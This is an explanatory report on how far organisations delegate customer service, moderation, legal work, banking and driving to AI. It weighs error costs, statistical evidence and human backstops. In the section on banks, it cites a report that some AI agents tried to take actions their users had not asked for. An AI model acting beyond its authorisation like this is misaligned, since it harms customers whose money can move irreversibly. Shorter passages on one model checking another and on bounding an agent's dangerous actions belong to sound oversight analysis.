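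Customer Experience Dive reports that Klarna's customer service costs fell from $0.32 per transaction in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, while customer satisfaction, by Klarna's account, held steady. Klarna's AI assistant launched about halfway through that period, so other factors may explain some of the drop. Klarna (2026) reports that its headcount has fallen by 49% since 2022. That figure covers the whole company, and Klarna had outsourced some of its customer service, so it is a poor measure of how many service jobs the assistant replaced.

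In 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring people for customer service again. In an interview excerpted by OODA Loop, he told a reporter that headlines calling this a retreat from AI were wrong. Klarna's AI assistant was still handling about 1.3 million errands a month, and the new staff were for more demanding conversations that the company had previously outsourced. Klarna seems to have corrected how it divides work between people and the assistant while continuing to give the assistant more to do.

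Dividing customer service between AI and people depends on the hand-over from one to the other. If a customer writes that a refund hasn't arrived, the assistant can check their identity, look up the order, find that the shop approved the refund two days ago and tell them when to expect the money. If the customer disputes a refused refund, the assistant should pass the conversation and account records to a person so that the customer needn't start again. CX Today, a trade publication, recommends sending disputes, complaints, exceptions to policy and distressed customers to people quickly. It also warns that companies that reward their systems for closing chats may discourage the hand-overs that customers need. Siemiatkowski has promised customers that "there will always be a human if you want."

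Customer service assistants, like medical systems, pass doubtful cases to a person, but they have an extra safeguard because the customer often knows when an answer is wrong and can ask for a human. This fails when the customer has no reason to doubt the answer. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight, and he believed it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) notes that a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The airline had to pay him about C$800, a small loss compared with the harm that errors in medicine or driving can cause.

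Other companies have saved a lot of time without having AI talk to customers. Customer service advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue a discount code, and now they type a prompt. AI tools have cut the time its advisers spend on a case by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026).

### Content moderation

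Social media companies have delegated much more of their content moderation (deciding which posts to remove) to machines. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, machines have made more than 90% of these decisions. But in January 2025 Meta estimated that one or two in every ten of its removals might have been mistakes. It was removing millions of posts a day, so that would mean hundreds of thousands of mistakes daily.

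Meta could tolerate the mistakes because most of them do little harm and are easy to reverse. The author of a wrongly removed post can appeal, and Meta can restore it. Human reviewers could not do the work at this scale. If a reviewer spent 20 seconds on each post, checking a billion posts a day would take about 700,000 people working eight-hour days. American law also protects platforms from most lawsuits over what users post and what the platforms remove, so users bear most of the harm.

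Some errors are much harder to reverse than others. A threat may reach thousands of people before Meta removes it, and a small business that loses its account may lose its customers too. In 2025 Meta decided to wait for a user's report before acting on less serious violations, and to require more confidence before its systems removed a post. It kept searching automatically for the most serious content, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, where missing a post is worse than removing a harmless one.

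### Legal research and drafting

Lawyers now commonly use AI to find precedents, summarise documents and write first drafts. Specialist legal products look up real documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, but they still make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in such products, including answers that cited a real case for a claim it did not support. The study tested products from 2024, so current rates are probably lower.

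Invented citations have become a routine problem for courts. The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in which a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on invented material. It had about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. The total tripled in just over nine months, but it grew by about five decisions a day both before and after early May, when it was 1,398. Charlotin also adds older decisions as he finds them, so the steady rate is only a rough sign that the problem has stopped accelerating.

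Of the 50 latest decisions that Charlotin listed in early May, 28 involved people representing themselves and 18 involved lawyers. He records monetary penalties of $1,000 to $17,200 for nine of the lawyers, and none for the people representing themselves. Courts also struck out briefs, ordered lawyers to take training and referred some to their professional bodies.

A few of the errors got past people whose job was to catch them. Georgia's supreme court threw out a trial court's order in a murder case and suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months because of invented and misrepresented precedents. A Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent legal authorities.

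### Why a lawyer still signs

In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry into the facts and the law. The court can fine, suspend or report that lawyer, which it can't do to a model, and the client can hold the lawyer responsible for bad work. Some courts are making the duty more explicit, and one southern US state now requires filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

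The duty is harder to meet because a brief can contain errors that take much longer to find than invented cases, which are easy to check for. The times below are rough guesses for finding one error in an ordinary brief.

| Error | How a lawyer finds it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | Look up the citation | Under a minute |
| Invented quotation | Search the real judgment for the words | A few minutes |
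| Real case that doesn't support the point | Read the judgment | Half an hour |
| Missing argument | Research the dispute again | Hours or days |

Suppose a homeowner sues a roofer over a leak, and the roofer's lawyer has AI draft a defence. The draft cites five real, relevant cases but doesn't mention that the homeowner sued after the legal deadline. In many courts, a defendant who doesn't raise the deadline early loses the right to rely on it, so the roofer may lose the case without ever learning that there was a winning defence. Nothing in the draft would look wrong, and the lawyer would discover the gap only by thinking about the dispute independently. In the verification cost model, a missing argument like this is much harder to check for than an invented case.

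Courts catch invented cases because they are easy to spot and the opposing side has a strong reason to look for them. Missing arguments rarely lead to a court order about AI, so the 2,184 decisions in the database are poor evidence of how often AI leads lawyers to miss arguments. Software can also look for invented references, and Charlotin himself has built a tool that does this. If lawyers adopt such tools, the number of sanctions could fall sharply without much improvement in the quality of legal reasoning.

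Lawyers have delegated more work to software where they can measure what it misses. In large lawsuits, each side may have to search millions of documents for relevant ones. Since 2012, American courts have accepted software that learns from a sample labelled by lawyers and then sorts the rest. The lawyers can estimate how many relevant documents the software missed by reading a random sample of those it rejected.

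### Fraud and credit

Banks have used software to block suspicious card payments automatically since the 1990s. When a customer pays, the software compares the amount, place and type of shop with the customer's habits and gives the payment a risk score within a fraction of a second. If the score is too high, the bank declines the payment and often texts the customer to ask whether it was genuine. There is little time for a person to review the payment first, because the customer is waiting at the till.

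Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, averaging $200 each. Its software blocks 700 of these and also 3,000 genuine payments. About four in five blocks are wrong, roughly the same error rate as the program that flags bleeding on head scans, yet the bank prevents $140,000 of fraud a day. Customers can quickly clear the false alarms themselves by replying to a text and paying again, whereas a radiologist has to examine each flagged scan. A false block can still cause trouble for someone who is abroad without another card.

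Banks also get feedback quickly. Customers usually notice a payment they didn't make within weeks, and their reports give the bank examples it can use to improve its software. US law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, so customers have reason to report fraud, and the banks and shops that bear most of the losses have reason to prevent it.

Credit decisions take longer to judge because a borrower may take a year or more to default. The lender also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so its records won't show if a new model wrongly refuses reliable applicants. Lenders already decide many applications for credit cards and small loans automatically, using scorecards that turn a few facts about the applicant into a number, but people still handle many business loans and unusual cases.

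Banks also have to validate the models they use. Under the approach set by US guidance in 2011, people who did not build a model examine its design and data, the bank monitors it in use, and staff compare its predictions with what later happened. A scorecard suits this process because it has fixed inputs and one output, and a validator can test it on millions of past loans. Scorecards also make it easier to give refused applicants the specific reasons that US law requires. An agent built on a large language model is harder to validate because it might read any document and take any of thousands of actions, and its supplier may replace the model several times a year. The Dallas Fed (2026) describes the general message to banks as innovation paired with governance, controls, testing and accountability.

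Banks have to validate both fraud and credit models, so validation can't fully explain the difference between the two areas. But a validator can compare a fraud model's predictions with the results within a couple of months, while checking a model for five-year business loans might take several years and perhaps require a recession.

### Outside agents and customers' money

In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase, Citi, Bank of America and the broker Charles Schwab said within a week of each other that outside AI agents could not move customers' money. They still let authorised services read balances, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Schwab was blocking Muse, a personal assistant Meta had launched in September, dozens of times a week. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, called letting in any outside agent "just too risky."

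An AI agent that reads a bank balance can expose private information, but a transfer it makes may be impossible to reverse. Once an instant payment arrives, the recipient can withdraw it within minutes, and the sender's bank can usually only ask for it back. The customer may also have no claim against the bank. According to an industry source in Dunya News' *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts* (2026), payments do not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the agent their password. The same story cites an Axios report that some agents had tried to take actions their users did not appear to have asked for.

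Banks also designed their fraud and identity checks for people, speakers warned at a conference covered in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. An agent that logs in with a customer's password can look like the customer. Fraud software trained on how people spend may block harmless agents and miss dangerous ones.

The banks have also been making customers responsible for their use of AI agents. Bank of America emailed customers asking them not to share passwords with AI assistants and said they might have to bear the consequences if they did, according to *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* (Keverenge, 2026). Citi changed its online agreement in November to make customers responsible for what their agents do, according to *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

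Banks would have a reason to block the agents even if the agents never made a mistake, because an agent could move customers' idle cash to an account that pays more. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, reports an estimate by the chief economist at the investment firm Apollo that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, nearly half their combined earnings.

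The ban on transfers could come from fear of errors or fear of losing deposits, since an agent that can only read balances can neither lose the money nor move it to a competitor. Bank of America wants a person to approve money leaving an account and is working out liability rules with agent developers, which would address errors. JPMorgan is building its own product to move customers' idle cash, which suggests that it objects more to outside control than to automatic transfers. If banks let outside agents move money between a customer's accounts at the same bank but not to another bank, even with the customer's approval, fear of losing deposits would be the better explanation.

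The online broker Robinhood has allowed more delegation to AI agents. Its accounts for agents keep the agent's funds separate, limit what the agent can do and include a switch to stop it, while the customer bears the risk. Delegation is more tolerable because a customer who puts $500 into such an account can lose no more than $500, even if the agent's trades are irreversible.

### Comparing tasks within a sector

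Sectors are hard to compare because a bank and a shop have different regulators, computer systems and customers. Comparing tasks within one sector avoids many of these differences. The same bank lets software block a payment in a second but won't let an outside AI agent send one. A law firm may let software sort a million documents but still have a lawyer sign a two-page motion. Klarna's assistant answers questions about orders, while people handle harder conversations. In each case, companies first delegated to software the tasks whose results people could check or undo.

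These pairs are not perfectly matched. The fraud software works for the bank while the outside agent works for the customer, and only a licensed lawyer may file for a client, however easy the motion is to check. Consumer credit is a more serious exception, because lenders automated small loans decades ago even though a bad loan takes months to show and the money is already gone by then. Lenders can accept this slow feedback because they spread their errors over thousands of small loans, and the interest on the good ones covers the expected losses. A household whose agent sends its savings to the wrong account has no way to spread the loss.

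## How rare must errors be before a machine may act alone?

Lenders can automate small loans because the machine's extra errors cost less than the labour it saves, and the same rule can be used to decide when a machine should act alone in other tasks. The rule works well for frequent errors that somebody notices and can correct, but badly for rare and severe ones, partly because nobody can measure how often they occur before the machine is in use.

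### The expected-cost rule

Consider a company that pays invoices from its suppliers. A clerk costs $8 per invoice and gets 0.8% of them wrong, while a machine costs $0.10 and gets 1% wrong. If the average error costs the company `L` dollars, the machine is cheaper when:

`(machine's error rate − clerk's error rate) × L < clerk's cost − machine's cost`

Here that means 0.002 × L < $7.90, so the machine is cheaper if an error costs less than $3,950. The machine makes a quarter more errors than the clerk, but most invoice errors cost far less than $3,950 to fix.

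The company could also pay someone $3 to check each invoice the machine handles. If the checker catches 60% of the errors, the check is worth paying for when:

`machine's error rate × share caught × L > cost of the check`

That gives 0.006 × L > $3, or a loss above $500. The table shows the expected cost per invoice, including errors.

| Loss per error | Clerk | Machine alone | Machine with a check |
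|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $8.40 | $0.60 | $3.30 |
| $500 | $12.00 | $5.10 | $5.10 |
| $2,000 | $24.00 | $20.10 | $11.10 |
| $3,950 | $39.60 | $39.60 | $18.90 |
| $10,000 | $88.00 | $100.10 | $43.10 |

The checked machine is always cheaper than the clerk in this example, because it leaves only 0.4% of invoices wrong. If the checker caught only 10% of errors, the clerk would be cheaper once an error cost more than $4,900. The company could also have the clerk's work checked, which would be the cheapest arrangement if an error cost more than $9,875. Breast-screening programmes do something similar when they pay two radiologists to read each mammogram.

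*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same condition for software that reads financial documents. Under this condition, no single confidence threshold suits every item on a document, because a wrong amount may cost thousands of dollars and a misspelled street name almost nothing.

Real costs are often higher than those in the example. *Queue & AI* (2026) adds the cost of delaying other work while a reviewer is busy. If each check delayed work worth $2, checking would pay only for losses above $833. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) also includes the fixed cost of a system, spread over the number of times the organisation uses it. If the invoice machine cost $100,000 to set up and errors cost $50 each, the company would have to process almost 13,000 invoices to recover the money.

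The rule also treats each case separately, but an agent's later actions may build on an earlier mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore assumes that the harm from an unreviewed action grows with the share of actions that nobody reviews. If harm did not grow this way, the cheapest policy would be to review either everything or nothing. In the paper's example, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of actions when the expected harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, and 92% when it is four-fifths. The parameters are invented and the model assumes that reviewers catch every error, so these percentages are less useful than the finding that partial review can be the best choice.

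### Errors that nobody can undo

An average loss can hide a few very expensive errors. Suppose one invoice in 100 gives new bank details, and an error on one of these loses $40,000 to a fraudster, while an error on any other invoice costs $20 to correct. The average error then costs about $420, which is below the $500 threshold, so under the rule the invoices should not be checked. Checking every invoice would indeed lose money, since it would cost $3 per invoice and save only about $2.50. But checking only the invoices with new bank details would cost three cents per invoice processed and save $2.40.

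The company should therefore apply the rule separately to each kind of case. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* proposes a separate limit for each critical kind of error, such as recording money paid out as money received. A system that exceeded any one limit would not be allowed to act alone, even if its average performance was good. However, a strict limit on a harmless kind of error would keep people doing work for no benefit.

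The average is also of little use to anyone who can't spread a loss over many cases, such as a small company that a single $40,000 fraud would put out of business. If an error kills someone, the gains from other cases go to other people.

### Errors that nobody sees

The company knows only about the errors that people report. A supplier who receives too little will complain, while one who receives too much may keep quiet. If half of the machine's errors are overpayments that nobody reports, a measured error rate of 1% means a true rate of 2%. If the clerk's measured rate is accurate, the machine is cheaper only when an error costs less than about $660, compared with $3,950 if the machine's true rate were 1%.

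The company can find hidden errors by taking a random sample of invoices and having someone reprocess them from the original documents. This costs more than waiting for complaints, and it works only if the second person can establish the right answer. Two careful people may read a smudged figure differently, and doctors disagree about many scans. Some apparent machine errors are therefore disagreements about the right answer, and some real errors go unnoticed because the checker makes the same mistake.

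### Errors that strike many cases at once

Two machines with the same average error rate can create very different workloads for the staff who correct their errors. Suppose a company processes 100,000 invoices a month. One machine gets a random 1% wrong, so staff correct about 1,000 invoices every month and can plan for it. Another makes no mistakes in 99 months out of 100 and gets every invoice wrong in the remaining month. Its average error rate is also 1%, but in that month staff would suddenly have 100,000 invoices to correct, 100 times as many as with the first machine.

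The loss per error would probably rise too, because mistakes would go uncorrected for longer. Something similar happened to Waymo's remote workers in the San Francisco power cut. The harm was limited, because the cars stopped when in doubt and none crashed. Slotkin (2026) reports in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* that they also crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

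Using several AI models doesn't remove the problem, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) had ten copies of a model forecast the answers to 50 questions. The correlation between two copies' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, was about 0.68. The number of independent forecasters that the group is worth is:

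`N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)`

For ten copies this gives 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. The group was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy.

Models from different companies also tend to be wrong together. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. This probably overstates the models' similarity, because any sensible forecasters will be wrong together when something surprising happens. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is better evidence because it tested whether models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer. Almost all pairs did so more often than chance would predict. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers allowed for the models' size, maker and design.

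When one model checks another, it catches fewer errors if both tend to make the same ones. If each model got 1% of invoices wrong and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on one invoice in 10,000. If the second model repeated half of the first one's errors, both would be wrong on one in 200.

### How many successes prove that failure is rare?

A company that has tested a machine without seeing a failure still can't conclude that it never fails. If the failure rate is `p`, the chance of `n` successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask how high `p` could be before such a clean run would have less than a 5% chance of happening. The answer is:

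`p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)`, or roughly `3/n`

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation called the *rule of three*. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, calculates the exact bound as 13.9% after 20 such trials and 5.8% after 50. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 2,995 trials without a failure.

The rule gives the minimum evidence needed, because it applies only when a test finds no errors, and most machines make some. In the invoice example, 373 invoices processed without an error would show that the machine's error rate was below the clerk's 0.8%. A machine with a 1% error rate would have only about a 2% chance of passing this test. The company would need results from about 13,000 invoices to detect reliably that such a machine was slightly worse than the clerk.

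The trials must also be independent, and shared errors violate this assumption. The machine that fails completely in one month out of 100 has an 89% chance of making no mistakes in its first year. The company would then have 1.2 million correct invoices, and the rule of three would put the error rate below one in 400,000, although the true rate is 1%. In effect, the company has run only 12 trials, one for each month, which gives an upper bound of about 22%. Invoices from one supplier that share a layout create the same problem on a smaller scale.

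Tests may also miss whole types of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) proposes that developers keep testing until they can show that the chance of a new type of failure is below a set limit. It bounds this chance using the failures seen so far. An older method, by the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good, also uses past failures to estimate the chance of new ones. If 10,000 test invoices produce 12 types of failure that each occurred only once, the chance that the next invoice fails in a new way is about 12 in 10,000. Both methods assume that the test cases resemble the real ones, which becomes less true as suppliers, fraudsters and software change.

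Bounds for agents that work in many steps require further assumptions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) calculates bounds on the chance that an agent will complete a dangerous task within a given number of attempts, and warns that these bounds rest on assumptions that audits do not test.

### RAND's 275 million miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research organisation, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the probability of a mile without a death was 99.9999989%. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used this formula for the miles needed without a death:

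`n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)`

`C` is the confidence level, here 95%, and `R` is the probability that a mile passes without a death. The result is about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. If one person did, the same method would require about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A test with an 80% chance of showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers would take 11 billion.

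Larger improvements take far fewer miles to prove. If the cars really had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, roughly 580 million miles would probably be enough to show it. Waymo has driven nearly half that. Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that companies cannot prove their cars safe by driving them is therefore less discouraging now than it was for the fleets of 2016. The conclusion still holds for testing before launch, because Waymo drove most of its miles while carrying paying passengers.

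The calculation also assumes that the cars, the roads and the way people use the cars stay the same. In an email quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025), software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini accepts RAND's conclusion under those assumptions. But companies change their software often and keep expanding into new places. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* argues that every update and every new area can weaken the evidence from past miles.

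This objection is serious for deaths but weaker for ordinary injuries. Over four weeks at two million miles a week, human drivers would have about 31 injury crashes on Waymo's roads, and Waymo would have about five. Engineers could therefore notice within a month if an update had removed most of that advantage. They could not detect a change in the death rate that quickly, or a new fault like passing school buses, which rarely injures anyone.

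### Which human should the machine beat?

The expected-cost rule doesn't require the machine to make fewer errors than a person. The invoice machine makes more, but the company that pays for the mistakes also receives the savings, and it still gains overall. In driving, the taxi firm saves the wages while passengers and pedestrians risk their lives, so it is reasonable to demand that the machine cause no more harm than a human driver.

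According to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026), everyone agrees that driverless cars must perform better than a human driver, but companies report their data so differently that there is no common way to prove it. People also disagree about which human drivers to compare the cars with. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is an average over all drivers, and alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. Leaving those crashes out gives only a rough standard for sober drivers, because some of them would have happened anyway.

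The choice of standard also changes how much evidence a company needs. The table applies RAND's formula to four standards.

| Standard | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Average American driver | 1.09 | 275 million |
| Average without alcohol-related crashes | about 0.64 | about 470 million |
| Five times as safe as average | 0.22 | about 1.4 billion |
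| Ten times as safe as average | 0.11 | about 2.7 billion |

Some campaigners want the permitted error rate to be close to zero. Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, points out that commercial aviation has almost no passenger deaths in a typical year, while American roads have about 40,000, and argues that the difference comes from what leaders accept as safe enough. But aviation reached its record over decades of flying and investigating accidents, so its history is a stronger argument for investigating every robotaxi crash than for keeping the cars off the road until they are nearly perfect.

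### People ask more of machines

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 1,745 Americans how safe a ride would have to be for them to take it. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median respondent thought 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. Respondents were also less willing to ride with a machine than with an equally safe human driver, at least when the ride was 75% or 90% safer than average. An earlier study, reported by Claims Journal (2018), found that people wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

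These are answers to hypothetical questions, and people may behave differently when a cheap, pleasant taxi is waiting. More than 60% of Americans told researchers at UC San Diego that they would probably or definitely avoid riding in a driverless car, but Waymo provides over a million rides a month in California alone. Pedestrians and cyclists, who are among the people most exposed to human drivers, viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did, according to research reviewed in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026).

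Medical staff apply a similar double standard. A Danish radiology department began using software to diagnose knee osteoarthritis, a form of joint wear, and the software got its first patient wrong. *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a small survey of 44 staff taken afterwards, at a single morning meeting. On average, they would accept errors 11.3% of the time from humans and 6.8% of the time from AI. In an earlier test, the software had been wrong 13% of the time and people 10–14% of the time, so neither would have met the staff's limit for AI.

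It is partly reasonable to hold machines to a higher standard than people. A machine's measured error rate may come from a short test, while people have centuries of experience with human mistakes, so a cautious person would want a margin of safety. Another reason is that one fault in a machine can affect many people. In a Swedish interview study, *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, two participants worried that a faulty system would repeat its mistake across many women, whereas one radiologist could miss only a few cancers in a day. Neither reason explains why someone would prefer a human driver to a machine known to be equally safe, so some of the difference in standards is probably prejudice.

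### The cost of waiting

High standards also lead to more deaths if they delay a machine that is safer than people. Slotkin, a neurosurgeon, notes that about 115 Americans die in crashes with human drivers on an average day, including the day the stalled Waymo cars made the news. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two futures. In one, consumers can buy self-driving cars in 2020 that are 10% safer than the average driver, and the cars become about 90% safer by 2035. In the other, regulators wait until 2040, when the cars are nearly perfect. By 2070 the early cars have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and her colleague David Groves ran.

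RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was running a company that developed self-driving vehicles, and said he had no influence on the work. The model's assumptions are a bigger concern. Most of the difference in deaths comes from a 20-year delay, and waiting one more year for evidence would lead to far fewer deaths. The model also assumes that cars improve mainly by driving more miles. But Waymo achieved its low crash rate with a few thousand cars on selected roads, so regulators can let companies learn from real driving without allowing cars that are barely safer than human drivers to be sold everywhere.

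Kalra thought the right standard was somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect, because a public backlash could stop the industry. If cars that were 10% safer replaced every human driver, about 36,000 Americans would still die on the roads each year, in crashes that people would blame on machines. Cruise lost its permits after a single crash, although Autonomous Vehicle International also cites the company's mishandling of its data afterwards.

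## When does a human backstop help?

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on how many errors the checker catches. The invoice example assumed 60%, but in experiments, people checking a machine's work often catch fewer. Some doctors do worse with a faulty tool than other doctors do with no tool. How well people check depends largely on when they get involved and how often the machine makes mistakes.

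### Four kinds of backstop

A person can approve every case before it takes effect, as doctors did at the start of Utah's prescription pilot. They can step in when the system requests help, as Waymo's remote workers do. They can check a sample afterwards, which is the plan for the pilot's last stage. Or they can take over in an emergency, as a Tesla owner must.

| Backstop | Time available | Skill needed | Cost |
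|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every case | As long as the case can wait | Often as much as doing the work | Rises with every case |
| Stepping in when asked | Seconds to hours | Enough to pick up a half-finished case | Rises with the number of hard cases |
| Sampling afterwards | Days or weeks | Enough to redo a case from scratch | Small, and set by the size of the sample |
| Taking over in an emergency | Often a second or two | Full skill, without warning | One person's whole attention |

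Each kind of backstop misses different errors. Stepping in on request works only if the system can detect that it is in difficulty, and a program that mistakes a tumour for a rib's shadow with high confidence won't flag the scan for review. Sampling rarely helps the person whose case went wrong, because if doctors review 5% of prescription renewals, about 19 out of 20 bad ones go unexamined. But it reveals common faults, which the company can then fix for everybody. Emergency takeover is cheap only when the person would have been there anyway, like an owner riding in their own car.

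### When checking takes as long as doing

A backstop makes a machine easier to authorise and to buy, because the regulator and the customer both expect somebody to catch its mistakes. But the time spent checking reduces what the machine saves:

`time saved per case = D − C − r × D`

Here `D` is the time the job takes without the machine, `C` is the time it takes to check the machine's version, and `r` is the share of cases the person has to redo. A doctor who takes 10 minutes to write a referral letter, takes three minutes to check a draft and rewrites one in ten drafts saves an average of six minutes a letter. If checking took nine minutes, the doctor would save nothing. A radiologist who has to read the whole scan to check a report likewise saves little or no time.

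*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors scored higher on treatment decisions when they used GPT-4, but took longer. In an earlier trial, GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. Better decisions may be worth the extra time, but they don't relieve a shortage of doctors.

An organisation can also save time by letting people check less carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use AI agents, and 69% of them agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code.

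### Doctors and wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) set out to measure how often readers go wrong when the software does. The researchers gave 20 British film readers 60 sets of mammograms with marks from a computer tool. Half the sets were from women with cancer, and the researchers had deliberately chosen many cancers that the tool missed. The readers recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, so the researchers showed the same films without the marks to 19 other readers, who recalled 68%.

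| What the tool did | Cancers | Recalled with the tool | Recalled without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the right place | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong places | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

The tool usually put about two marks on each case, most of them false, so readers may have learned that an unmarked film was probably normal. They may have searched those films less thoroughly, or noticed something odd and let the lack of a mark reassure them. Some readers didn't notice that the tool was missing far more cancers than it had in an earlier trial. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, five said its marks were more useful than in that trial.

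The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. But 12 of the 20 readers with the tool were radiologists, compared with six of the 19 without it, so differences in qualifications probably favoured the group with the tool, which did worse. Six of the cancers may have been impossible to see on the films, and leaving them out narrows the gap to 61% with the tool against 73% without it. The tool failed on two thirds of the cancers, which is the more important limit. In the earlier trial, which had a more realistic mix, the tool made no significant difference to readers' accuracy. According to *The message matters*, later experiments have also found that people miss fewer cancers than they would unaided when the prompts are right, and more when the prompts fail.

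Experience only partly protects doctors from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the rates were 82.3% and 45.5%.

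The effect is usually smaller than that. A 2011 review of 74 studies by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, according to *Automation bias* (Nexus of Ethics, Psychology, Morality, Philosophy and Health Care, 2026). If doctors would get 20% of decisions wrong unaided, wrong advice would raise that to about 25%. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) tested 120 medical students and found that correct alerts cut the number of prescribing errors they missed by 38–47%, while wrong alerts raised it by 25–33%. A tool that is right nine times in ten would therefore do much more good than harm.

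Training doesn't remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on AI that included evaluating its output critically. Half could consult ordinary ChatGPT-4o recommendations on six written cases, and they scored 84.9% on average. The other half got recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases, and they averaged 73.3%. Nobody worked without AI, so the trial can't show whether the faulty advice was worse than none.

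Showing sources can make wrong advice more convincing. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer multiple-choice questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer with citations. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When doctors had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the citations seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. The difference is large, though it is based on few cases.

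The study's counts also imply that the AI's own answers were right in 644 of the 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The doctors improved by using the AI, but they would have scored even higher by copying it every time. This means that adding a human check can lower accuracy as well as raise it. It doesn't justify removing the doctor, because exam questions leave out most of what a doctor learns from a patient.

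### Approval fatigue

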